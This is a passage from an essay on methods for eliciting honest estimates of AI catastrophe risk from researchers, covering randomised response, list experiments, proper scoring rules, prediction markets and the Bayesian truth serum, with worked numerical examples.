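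The formula also depends on everyone following the instructions. If one respondent in ten distrusts the wheel and replies "false" whatever it shows, the estimate falls from 40% to 31%. Confused respondents can raise the estimate instead. If only 5% hold the view and a tenth of all respondents reply at random, the estimate rises to 9.5%, almost double the true figure. Researchers who assume that a higher figure is more honest would count this as a success. *Unraveling honest responding* (Zaal, Ongena and colleagues, 2026), a review of 121 experiments on reducing dishonest answers, calls this assumption the "more-is-better" fallacy.

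Randomised response often confuses respondents. In one version, they draw a card that may tell them to say "yes" or "no" regardless of the truth. *Self-Administered Field Surveys on Sensitive Topics* describes a trial of such a forced-choice design in which many people apparently misunderstood the instructions, even with experienced interviewers. Letting people privately mark their own answers was simpler and at least as accurate as having them answer aloud, and more people answered the sensitive questions. *More is not always better*, which tests randomised response against individuals' true answers, also reports that earlier results for such techniques were inconsistent and depended heavily on the details.

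AI researchers would probably understand the wheel used in randomized response better than most people do, but they would also notice sooner that an answer of "true" is still evidence about them.

### List experiments

A *list experiment* hides the sensitive view inside a count. Zaal and colleagues describe a German example in which participants read four statements about subjects such as the minimum wage and motorway speed limits, and reported only how many they believed. A randomly chosen group saw the same four plus a fifth, that humans don't cause global warming. If the average count is 2.0 without the fifth statement and 2.4 with it, about 40% of people believe that statement.

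For AI researchers, the fifth statement could again be "I put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more". Ines would report only the number of statements she agrees with, such as "three". The instructions are easier than those for randomised response, and she doesn't have to trust a wheel. But if she agreed with all five statements, her answer would reveal her view on the risk, so the organisers would need the other four to be harmless statements that few people accept together.

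The method greatly reduces precision, because opinions about the harmless statements add random variation. Suppose people agree with two of the four harmless statements on average, with a standard deviation of one, and that these views are unrelated to their views on catastrophe. With 1,000 participants split evenly between the two groups, the estimate has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

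| Method | Standard error with 1,000 people | People needed to reach 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 1.5 points | 1,000 |
| Randomised response, $p$ = 0.75 | 3.1 points | about 4,100 |
| List experiment, four harmless statements | 6.7 points | about 18,700 |

In 2023 AI Impacts had 18,459 working email addresses for researchers. Even if all of those researchers had answered, a list experiment would have been slightly less precise than asking 1,000 of them directly. The organisers could reduce this loss of precision by choosing harmless statements on which opinions vary less or tend to offset each other.

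List experiments sometimes reveal concealed opinions and behaviour. Roughly two thirds of the 20 papers that Zaal and colleagues list for the technique reported a significant reduction in socially desirable answers. Holbrook and Krosnick, in *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, found that fewer people in a US telephone survey reported voting when they could answer secretly. But the bias is usually modest. An analysis of thirty years of list experiments, summarised in PoliSciData's *Sensitivity Bias in Surveys*, found that it was often below 10 percentage points and sometimes negligible.

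A bias of that size among AI researchers would matter, since a shift of eight points is enough to lower ESPAI's median of 5%. But a list experiment probably couldn't detect it. Even if all 2,704 people who answered the 2023 question about long-run outcomes had taken part in one, the margin of error would have been about eight points, and comparing the result with direct answers from a separate group would add more error.

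Both indirect methods estimate a share of respondents, so they can't recover the 10% probability that Ines has in mind. To estimate a median, the organisers would have to repeat the exercise with several thresholds, and each repetition would require more respondents or more patience from the same ones. Organisers who want to know whether privacy matters would do better to start with the randomised comparison of named and anonymous answers, which needs fewer people and collects probabilities directly.

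ESPAI, Zhang and colleagues' survey, the UCL survey, Bensinger's survey and the Delphi study all used direct questions rather than randomised response or list experiments.

Neither method would correct for researchers who never respond, because people who don't open a survey never see the wheel or the list. Hiding Dietterich's answer would not have addressed his objection to ESPAI's questions. If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more are twice as likely as their colleagues to respond, they will be overrepresented in a randomised response survey even if everyone answers honestly.

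## Paying for accuracy with proper scoring rules

Privacy removes one reason for researchers to misreport their estimates, and paying them more for reporting the number they believe can further encourage honest answers. Organisers of forecasting tournaments have rewarded accuracy for years on questions about elections, epidemics and economic output by comparing each forecast with what happened. This method is hard to apply to human extinction because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

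### Why an honest forecast scores best

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment, but an obvious rule can reward people for misreporting their beliefs. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a meteorologist who reports a probability $p$ of rain and is paid $p$ dollars if it rains and $1-p$ dollars if it doesn't. Under this rule, anyone who thinks an event is unlikely earns the most on average by reporting 0%. Suppose Ines, the hypothetical company researcher, is paid this way for predicting whether an AI system will pass some test this year, and she thinks the chance is 10%. She would earn 82 cents on average by reporting 10%, but 90 cents by reporting 0%.

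Under a *proper* scoring rule, forecasters expect to do best by reporting the probability they believe. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (Some versions double it.) Let $b$ be the forecaster's belief and $r$ the report. The expected penalty is

$$b(1-r)^2 + (1-b)r^2 = (r-b)^2 + b(1-b).$$

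The forecaster can't affect the last term. The term before it is zero when $r = b$ and positive for any other report, so honest reporting minimizes the expected penalty.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Its expected value is $b\ln r + (1-b)\ln(1-r)$. The slope is $b/r - (1-b)/(1-r)$, which is positive when $r$ is below $b$ and negative when $r$ is above it. The best report is therefore again $b$.

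The Brier and logarithmic scores penalise errors at small probabilities very differently. Suppose someone believes the chance of a disaster is 1%, and an organiser scales both payments so that answering 50% would cost this person about $240 on average. Reporting 0.1% instead of 1% would cost 8 cents under the Brier score and $5.30 under the logarithmic score. For this reason, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend the logarithmic score for existential risks. They also like its infinite penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens. But no organiser can collect an infinite fine, and any cap weakens the incentive for people with very low estimates to report them accurately.

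These proofs assume that forecasters care only about their average payment. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) considers an analyst who can lock in a certain payment of 75 by reporting 50%. An analyst who dislikes risk enough will do that even if an honest report pays more on average, which would push low estimates up. The paper also cites a result about organisers who don't know how their forecasters feel about risk. If they use fixed payments that depend on the event, they can generally learn only whether a forecaster thinks the event is more likely than not, so they couldn't tell a researcher at 5% from one at 40%.

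Many forecasting competitions don't reward people in a way that makes honest probabilities their best strategy. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) point out in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments paid only the top few forecasters, which encouraged people to distort their probabilities. For example, suppose ten people all believe an event has a 10% chance and nine of them say so. The tenth can say 9% and win outright whenever the event doesn't happen, which is nine times in ten.

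### When reputation is also at stake

Even a proper score has to compete with everything else a researcher cares about. Suppose a researcher believes the risk of catastrophe is 20%, but colleagues regard 2% as a respectable answer. Let $s$ be this socially safe number, and suppose the damage to the researcher's reputation grows with the square of the distance from it. If $k$ is the weight of reputation relative to the Brier penalty, the researcher wants to minimise

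$$(r-b)^2 + k(r-s)^2.$$

The slope is zero when $(r-b) + k(r-s) = 0$, so the best report is

$$r = \frac{b+ks}{1+k}.$$

When reputation and the score matter equally, $k$ is 1 and the researcher reports 11%. Larger payments reduce $k$:

| Payment | $k$ | Report |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2% |
| Original | 1 | 11% |
| Twice as large | 0.5 | 14% |
| Four times as large | 0.25 | 16.4% |
| Seventeen times as large | 0.06 | 19% |

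The first row assumes a researcher who doesn't mind misreporting. One who does would report more than 2% even without payment. The squared cost is also a simplification, because answers up to 5% may do little harm to a researcher's reputation while higher ones damage it badly.

Organisers could spend the money more efficiently by concentrating the incentive where they expect shading. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) includes a proper rule that does this by being much steeper between two chosen thresholds. With thresholds at 0% and 25%, the rule would be two and a half times as steep as an ordinary quadratic rule between them, and half as steep above 25%. The researcher in the example would report about 15% instead of 11%.

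Under the model, organisers could also detect reticence by varying the payment at random. If participants offered more money give higher estimates on average, those offered less may be shading theirs downwards. The extra money may also just make people think harder, so organisers would need harmless comparison questions, as in a test of anonymity. These methods only work for questions that are resolved while participants still care about the money.

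### Nobody collects after extinction

No one can collect a penalty after human extinction, so a forecaster can be penalized only if humanity survives. Under the Brier score, that penalty is $r^2$, where $r$ is the reported probability of extinction. If the forecaster believes the probability is $b$, the expected penalty is $(1-b)r^2$. Reporting zero minimizes it, whether the forecaster believes the risk is 1% or 90%.

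Switching to another proper rule doesn't help. Under any proper rule, a respondent who is certain of survival gets the highest payment by reporting 0%. Other respondents are also paid only if they survive, so everyone who cares about the money should report 0%.

When reputation is added back in, the scoring rule moves the report further from the researcher's belief. A researcher who believes $b = 20\%$ and regards $s = 2\%$ as safe would choose the report $r$ that minimises $(1-b)r^2 + k(r-s)^2$. With $k = 1$, the best report is 1.1%, lower than the 2% this person would have given if only reputation mattered.

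Catastrophes with survivors are easier to score. Suppose a researcher puts the probability of catastrophe at $b$ and expects to have a chance $c$ of collecting and enjoying the payment after one, but is sure to collect it otherwise. The researcher's best report is then $bc/(bc+1-b)$. If $b$ is 20%, the best report is 18.4% when $c$ is 90%, 11.1% when $c$ is 50%, and 2.4% when $c$ is 10%. ESPAI's question covers extinction and permanent disempowerment together, and permanently disempowered people may be unable to enforce a contract.

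An organiser could instead pay first and ask for the money back later. If we ignore interest, someone who sees a 20% chance of extinction before the repayment date should be willing to take $100 now and promise $125 later. But someone who badly needs cash or doesn't expect anyone to collect the debt would also accept those terms.

Long delays do similar damage. If ESPAI's open-ended extinction question had a deadline of 2100, the optimists could eventually win, but at 5% interest, $1,000 in 2100 is worth about $27 today. If $k$ is 1 for an immediate payment, the delay raises it to 37, and the researcher who believes the probability is 20% reports 2.5% instead of 11%. Delay may also make people less careful. According to Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, earlier research suggests that forecasters make stronger, more theory-driven predictions when they won't learn the answer for a long time.

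Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, have the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* uses the 2100 US presidential election as an example. Hardly any useful information about the winner will appear before 2099, so a trader with a slightly better estimate today can gain little from it for decades.

### Scoring what happens sooner

One way around the delay is to score forecasts of events in the next few years and use the results as evidence about whose longer-term forecasts to believe. AI progress provides many such events. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had published a result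 of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, accuracy on such questions was almost unrelated to views on long-run risk. The detailed results suggest one reason. On four measures of AI progress, subject experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for superforecasters. Experts also gave higher estimates of AI risk, so these results seem to favour those more worried about AI. But experts were further off on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have been better informed about AI, or they may have expected more from every technology and been right only about AI.

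On questions within the experts' own fields, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple formula that assumed nothing would change. That formula would also do extremely well on questions about extinction in every year before an extinction happened.

Forecasters can try to choose short-term questions that matter more. Hadshar describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Together they looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds.

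*Conditional forecasts* connect a near-term event to a distant one. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be running a company's research without human help by 2030. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 18% if that happens and 2% if it doesn't, which gives her overall estimate of 10%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose a measure of how useful the near-term question is. It divides the gap between forecasters' average estimates in the two cases by how much forecasters disagree within each case. If forecasters' estimates average 15% in one case and 5% in the other, with a standard deviation of 5 points in both, the ratio is 2. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would score close to zero, because the answer shouldn't change anyone's estimate of AI risk.

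In 2030 an organiser could score only Ines's 50%. If she wanted to look moderate, she could report 6% instead of 18%, which would lower her overall estimate to 4% without affecting her score. The exercise does make later evasion more awkward, because if the event she named happens, colleagues can ask why she hasn't raised her estimate.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people who want to know what a policy would achieve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses mask mandates as an example. A forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives may still predict more COVID-19 deaths if a government mandates them than if it doesn't, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when many people are dying. Similarly, the risk of an AI catastrophe could be higher in worlds with a strict treaty if only a frightening accident would get countries to sign one. Organisers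 can avoid this problem by asking what would happen if a government adopted the policy immediately. But if the government doesn't adopt it, nobody observes the outcome, so the forecast can't be scored against it.

### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Monrad and colleagues proposed *reciprocal scoring* for questions like these. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into separate groups and pay each person for coming close to the other group's median, which gives a result within days. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the hope that the truth will be a Schelling point, an answer people settle on without talking to each other, because they all expect the others to aim for it.

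Other answers can be stable too. Karger, Monrad and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They win a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious work, and in each case nobody gains by changing their answer alone. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and think they would reach the same answer by doing it themselves, only 500 million remains stable.

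To test the method, the team recruited participants online in June 2021 and had them forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The team randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. A separate group of 17 superforecasters answered the same questions. The errors in this table are in standard deviations, measured from the control group's average, so lower is better:

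| Group | Prizes for | Median error, central forecast | Median error, full range of forecasts | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Luck | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | Matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Brier scoring | Matching the outcome | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Superforecasters | Matching the outcome | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 minutes |

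Paying people to match superforecasters worked about as well as paying them to match reality (the Brier group), although the Brier group did significantly better on the full range of forecasts. Both groups clearly beat the control group. In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of US COVID-19 deaths under 13 policy options. The teams largely agreed, and the researchers argue that the teams' recommendations hold up in hindsight.

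The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people try, but much weaker evidence that it makes them candid, because few people have a reason to hide their opinion about the price of oil. Participants also knew that their target was a panel with a proven record, whereas no panel has a record of predicting extinction. The comparison with Brier scoring is imperfect too, because only the five most accurate people won a prize, and that payment scheme isn't proper.

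On a sensitive subject, the method could make reticence worse. Karger, Monrad and colleagues assume that forecasters care both about being right and about matching the others. If $\alpha$ and $\pi$ are the weights of these two aims, and $m$ is what a forecaster expects the others to report, the best report is

$$r = \frac{\alpha b + \pi m}{\alpha + \pi}.$$

This formula is the same as the one for a shaded report, except that the crowd's answer replaces the socially safe number. The pull toward the crowd does no harm in the model, because each forecaster's best guess about everyone else's estimate is their own estimate. But suppose a researcher believes 20% and expects nervous colleagues to report 5%. If the researcher gives the two numbers equal weight, they report 12.5%. Tripling the prize lowers the report to 8.75%.

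The team recognises this danger and recommends choosing forecasters with records good enough that nobody expects them to be biased. It also considers people with private information, who will ignore what they know if they think the other group doesn't know it. If the other group has 50 people and each has a 10% chance of finding the same information, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. That is reassuring if the information is in an obscure newspaper article. But if it is a confidential test result at an AI company, each person's chance of finding it might be 0.1%, and the whole group would then miss it 95% of the time.

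The 2022 tournament offered bonuses for predicting other participants' forecasts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the people who did this best gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They may have had better judgement. But if participants partly assumed that others agreed with them, anyone whose estimate was near the group's median would have had an advantage, and someone who believed the risk was 50% would have done badly even if that was right. The institute treats this skill as a possible early sign of long-range accuracy, and it will take decades to find out whether it is one.

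### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, try to repair the incentives by having forecasters take turns. Each person sees all the earlier forecasts, adds what they know and reports a new probability. After each report, the market has a small, fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the last forecast stands in for the outcome. The final few people get a flat fee, and everyone else is paid according to how much they moved the forecast towards the last one.

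If the previous forecast was $q_0$, Ines reports $q$, and the last person reports $z$, her payment is proportional to

$$z\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-z)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}.$$

Suppose she raises the forecast from 5% to 10%, and one unit is worth $100. She earns $3.56 if the market closes at 12% and loses $2.42 if it closes at 4%. If she repeats the 5%, she gets nothing. This discourages people from copying each other, whereas copying would pay well in a scheme that rewarded simple agreement.

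Ines might try to mislead the people after her, for example by reporting an extreme number so that their forecasts become more extreme too. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this stops being worthwhile when enough people with independent information follow her. The number needed depends heavily on how much each of them knows. Suppose the organisers want Ines's expectation of the last forecast to differ from her own belief by at most one percentage point. If everyone after her has a clue that points the right way about 72% of the time, and every possible clue has at least a 10% chance of turning up, their formula guarantees this with 52 people. If the clues are right only 57% of the time, it takes about 540. Fewer people might be enough in practice, because the formula gives an upper limit on the distortion.

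This market can close and pay participants this afternoon, so extinction doesn't prevent payment. Its assumptions are harder to satisfy. Participants must start from the same prior beliefs, reason perfectly, be indifferent to risk and have information that is independent once the true answer is given. AI researchers read many of the same papers, so their information probably isn't independent in this way, and they don't seem to share prior beliefs either. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that specialists and superforecasters in the tournament argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and neither side moved the other much. If they had differed only in their information, they should have moved closer together.

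Honesty in this market is also only an *equilibrium*: it is each person's best choice if everyone else is honest. If Ines expects later forecasters to move the number back to a respectable 2%, she will lose money by raising it to 10%. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, where no underlying value anchors the price. It also discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, but the traders had believed they were betting on the replications, so the result is not clear evidence that self-resolving markets work. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that experiments on paying people according to other people's answers are few and have had mixed results.

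### How a share of votes became a probability

When organisers make a question scorable, its results can be misreported. For the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, they asked experts to forecast what share of panelists would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid. They asked about votes because people may still disagree in 2030 about which description is correct, but anyone can count the votes. The average expert forecast that 23% of panelists would choose "rapid", which the institute announced as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

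A person's best answer equals their own probability of rapid progress only under special conditions. The panel scores answers by their squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible vote shares, weighted by how likely the person thinks each one is. If the panel will be unanimous and correct, the share will be either 100% or 0%, so someone who sees a 23% chance of rapid progress should answer 23%.

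titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through a case where the panel is fallible. Suppose this person expects about 90% of panelists to say "rapid" if progress is rapid and about 20% to say it if it isn't. The best answer is then roughly 35%, even though the person's own probability is still 23%. If the panel scored answers by their absolute error instead, the best answer would be 20%. A participant would need to know the scoring rule and do this calculation partway through a long survey.

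Probably few people did. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of it describing the three scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it. In a footnote, the organisers described it as a question about the probability of how panelists would choose, which is different again. titotal concludes that nobody can tell which question the respondents thought they were answering. If most of them misread it as asking for their own probability, the original 23% may have been closer to what they believed than the corrected description.

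Critics raised the problem in November 2025, and the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Ezra Karger, who works on the panel, defended the design. He argued that a stubborn panelist might call progress rapid whatever happens, and that asking about the whole panel separates that person's opinion from the group's in a way researchers can reward. He added that this was one question in a long report with five main findings, each with other evidence behind it. titotal accepted that the rest of the report might be fine, but recommended asking people directly for their own probability and adding a separate question to score.

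A commenter on titotal's article pointed out that asking about other people may also make it easier for respondents to be truthful. Someone embarrassed to predict rapid progress can attribute the prediction to the panel. But the answer then combines the respondent's own view with a guess about everyone else's, and researchers can't use a single number to separate the two.

By spring 2026 the panel was using a clearer form for at least one question. It asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts' median was 80%. This is a probability of an event that organisers can check, though the outcome depends on how panelists vote as well as on the technology. The same approach can't work for extinction, because no panelists would be left to vote.

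## The Bayesian truth serum

Proper scoring rules compare forecasts with outcomes, which nobody could do after human extinction. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published the Bayesian truth serum, a method that compares people's answers only with other people's answers. He meant it for questions about opinions, tastes and private behaviour, where survey organisers cannot check whether a reply is true. The method is a formula for paying respondents, so it can only influence people who want the money and believe that honesty will earn it.

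### Two questions and two scores

Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and predicts how other respondents will answer it (a meta-prediction). Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is at least 10% or below 10%. Ines, the hypothetical company researcher, answers "at least 10%" and predicts that 33% of respondents will say the same.

The organisers then give each answer an *information score*. For answer $k$ it is

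$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k},$$

where $\bar{x}_k$ is the share of respondents who chose that answer and $\bar{y}_k$ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. (The geometric mean of $n$ numbers is the $n$th root of their product.) An answer scores above zero if it is more common than respondents collectively predicted. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, call such answers "surprisingly common".

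Suppose 45% of respondents answer "at least 10%" and each predict that 33% of respondents will give that answer, while the other 55% answer "below 10%" and each predict 28%. The geometric mean of the predictions is about 30% for "at least 10%" and 70% for "below 10%". The score for "at least 10%" is ln(0.45/0.30), or about 0.41, and the score for "below 10%" is ln(0.55/0.70), or about −0.24. The majority answer gets a negative score because it was less common than respondents predicted.

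Respondents also get a *prediction score*, which encourages them to take the forecast seriously. If $y_{ik}$ is the share that respondent $i$ predicted for answer $k$, the prediction score is

$$\alpha\sum_k \bar{x}_k \ln\frac{y_{ik}}{\bar{x}_k}.$$

The sum runs over all the possible answers, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets how much predictions count. A perfect forecast scores zero and any other forecast scores less. With $\alpha = 1$, the two kinds of respondent in the example receive:

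| | Says "at least 10%", predicts 33% | Says "below 10%", predicts 28% |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | 0.405 | −0.241 |
| Prediction score | −0.031 | −0.065 |
| Total | 0.374 | −0.306 |

The totals for all respondents add up to zero, as they always do when $\alpha$ is 1.

The geometric mean is sensitive to very low predictions. If 99 people predict 30% and one predicts 0.0001%, the mean drops to 26%. A single prediction of zero would make the mean zero and the score infinite, so organisers need to set a minimum prediction. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to training language models, handles this by keeping predicted probabilities away from 0 and 1.

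### Why honesty can pay

The same formula can reward Ines for saying "at least 10%" and a sceptical colleague for saying "below 10%" because people's own opinions influence their guesses about everyone else. Ines thinks 33% of respondents share her view, and she knows that sceptics will guess lower. She therefore expects the average prediction to be below 33%, which would make her answer surprisingly common. The colleague thinks 72% will say "below 10%" and expects worried people like Ines to predict less than that, so the colleague also expects the honest answer to be surprisingly common.

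If both treat their own predictions as certain and know how each camp predicts, their expected information scores are roughly:

| | From answering "at least 10%" | From answering "below 10%" |
|---|---|---|
| Ines, who believes at least 10% | 0.11 | −0.05 |
| The colleague, who believes below 10% | −0.05 | 0.02 |

Both expect to score better by being honest. The colleague will score lower than expected, because 45% of respondents turn out to share Ines's view. The colleague couldn't have known that in advance, and a low score doesn't mean that someone lied.

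The general proof uses Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability after learning something new. Let $\omega$ be the true distribution of opinion in the field, which nobody knows, and let $s$ be the opinion of some other respondent. If everyone is honest and the sample is large, the observed share for answer $k$ is $P(k \mid \omega)$, and the other respondent's prediction for it is $P(k \mid s)$. Suppose also that once $\omega$ is known, one person's opinion gives no further clue to another's. Then

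$$\frac{P(k \mid \omega)}{P(k \mid s)} = \frac{P(\omega \mid k, s)}{P(\omega \mid s)}.$$

The information score is the logarithm of the left side, averaged over respondents. On the right side, Ines's answer affects only the numerator, which is the probability that someone would give to the true state of opinion, $\omega$, after learning that one person believes $k$ and another believes $s$. Choosing an answer is therefore like submitting a forecast of $\omega$ that receives a logarithmic score. Because that score is proper, she expects to do best with the forecast based on what she really believes, which means giving her real answer.

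*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) reaches the same result more simply. It shows that the method in effect pays people for how much their answer reveals about the whole group, beyond what a randomly chosen respondent's answer reveals. Distorting an answer can't add information, so it can't raise the expected payment.

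### What the proof assumes

The Bayesian truth serum requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about how opinion might be distributed, which economists call a *common prior*, and then update those beliefs correctly using their own opinion. Two people with the same opinion would then make the same prediction. Weaver and Prelec, who support the method, doubt that real people do this. They say that a belief about the group formed without reference to one's own view "probably has little psychological reality", and that like-minded people's predictions vary a lot. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), which proposes a rival method, says that "no scenario" is known in which it would be reasonable to require people with the same opinion to end up with the same beliefs about the group.

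There is good support for a weaker version of the assumption, that people who hold an opinion think it more common than other people do. In a 1977 experiment, students who were willing to walk around campus wearing a "Repent" sign gave higher estimates than unwilling students of how many others would agree to do it. Dozens of later studies found the same pattern. If the pattern holds consistently, the method can give roughly the right incentives even when the proof doesn't strictly apply.

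Among AI researchers, published survey results could weaken that link. Researchers who remember that 38% of participants in the 2023 ESPAI put the risk at 10% or more might predict the same share in the next survey, whatever they believe. If everyone made that prediction and expected it to be right, both answers would have an expected score of zero, and the scoring would no longer reward honesty.

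The sample must also be large, because respondents' own answers count towards the shares used to score them. Suppose Ines is one of ten respondents, and three of the other nine say "at least 10%". Joining them raises their share from 33% to 40%, which adds 0.18 to her score. Joining the other six raises their share from 67% to 70%, which adds only 0.05. She therefore has a reason to choose the rarer answer, whatever she believes. With a thousand respondents, this effect almost disappears.

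Finally, respondents have to trust the organisers, since few people will work through the proof in the middle of a survey. Explaining the payment in detail might not help. In *Belief Elicitation*, an experiment with a different truth-rewarding rule, participants who received clear information about their incentives made errors more than 40% of the time, and only 15% consistently reported the truth.

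### Other equilibria

Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium, but he did not prove that it is the only one.

Suppose AI researchers all know that alarming answers are bad for a career. Whatever they believe, each has a 99% chance of answering "below 10%" and a 1% chance of answering "10% or above", and everyone predicts these frequencies. Both answers are then exactly as common as predicted, so both have an information score of ln(1), or zero. A worried researcher can't raise her score by switching to her honest answer, and 1% of the field appears worried in the survey, whether the true figure is 5% or 60%.

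If all respondents gave the opposite of their real answers and predicted each other's answers accordingly, they would also get the same scores as if they had all been honest, because the formula doesn't depend on what the answers mean. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but a shared habit of playing down risk is quite plausible.

The value of $\alpha$ affects whether respondents would prefer the honest equilibrium. When it is 1, the average total score is zero in every equilibrium, so respondents as a group gain nothing from honesty. When it is lower, the average total is $1-\alpha$ times the average information score, which is positive if answers are informative. In the example above, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5, the reward for breaking a taboo would be small, averaging about 0.025 points if everyone were honest, compared with zero if everyone followed the 99% habit.

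The method is more promising when people misjudge their colleagues. The Noisy Channel's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Bayesian Truth Serum* (2010) discusses groups whose members are wrong about what the others think. If a market pays such people for guessing the group's opinion, they have an incentive to bet on their mistaken guess, and the result may not reflect what the group believes. Prelec's method also asks for people's own opinions. If many AI researchers were privately worried and each thought that few others were, honest answers of "at least 10%" would be much more common than predicted, so they would score very well.

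### Psychologists admitting to bad research

The test most relevant to AI researchers was also a survey of professionals about an awkward subject. In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec reported an anonymous survey of academic psychologists at major US universities. They emailed 5,964 people, and 2,155 responded. The survey asked whether respondents had ever engaged in each of ten questionable research practices, from leaving results out of a paper to inventing data. It also asked them to estimate how many other psychologists had engaged in each one, and how many of those would admit it.

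The team randomly divided respondents into two groups. It told the control group that it would donate to charity on each person's behalf. It told the truth-serum group that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as measured by a scoring system published in the journal Science, and gave them a link to the article. Donating to charity let the team reward honesty without finding out who had admitted to what.

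| Practice | Admitted, control group | Admitted, truth-serum group | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% | 2.75 |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% | 1.57 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% | 1.45 |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% | 1.18 |
| Leaving out some of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% | 0.98 |

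The effect was larger for practices that respondents found harder to defend, as one would expect if people are more likely to hide what they are more ashamed of. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, only two of the ten differences were statistically significant: those for stopping early and for claiming to have predicted a finding. Falsifying data had the largest relative increase, but so few people admitted to it that the difference could be due to chance.

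If the truth serum had a similar effect on AI researchers, with an odds ratio of 1.5, the share giving at least a 10% risk would rise from 38% to 48%. But the higher estimates would not necessarily be more honest, because AI researchers can shade their estimates in either direction. A higher rate of admission among psychologists is probably more honest, since they have little reason to confess to misconduct they didn't commit.

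The design also can't show what caused the change. The team told the truth-serum group that honesty mattered, that a published algorithm would score their honesty and that a charity would lose money if they lied. The team acknowledged that it couldn't separate the effect of asking for honesty from that of the financial incentive.

The survey's extra questions provide another way to estimate hidden opinions. If 30% of people admit to something, and respondents think that only half of those who have done it would admit it, the true rate may be 60%. *The Use of Questionable Research Practices to Survive in Academia* used this method with PhD candidates. In one group, 31% admitted to gift authorship (listing someone as an author who hasn't earned it). The group estimated that 40% of their colleagues had done it and that 42% of those would admit it. Together with the 31% who admitted it, the 42%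 estimate implies a true rate of about 73%.

A survey could ask AI researchers what share of their worried colleagues would admit it in the survey. If 38% reported a risk of at least 10%, and respondents thought that 80% of the people who held that view would report it, the corrected share would be 47.5%. The correction would depend entirely on the respondents' guess. In the PhD survey, different methods gave estimates from 31% to 73%, so this approach is better for showing that reticence may be large than for measuring it.

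### Invented names and coin flips

When people report their opinions or past behaviour, nobody can tell which answers are false. Weaver and Prelec solved this by asking people whether they recognised 72 names and terms, 24 of which the researchers had made up. Anyone who claimed to recognise an invented one was either lying or careless.

Their first experiment had 133 participants. Some were told that honest answers would score better on average and that the top-scoring third would each receive $25. In the control group, a random third received $25. Half of each group were also offered 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognise. Even when they could earn money by exaggerating, people in the truth-serum group claimed to recognise fewer invented items than the control group, and about as many real ones. They also spent nearly a minute longer on the questionnaire, so some of the improvement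 may have come from answering more carefully rather than more honestly.

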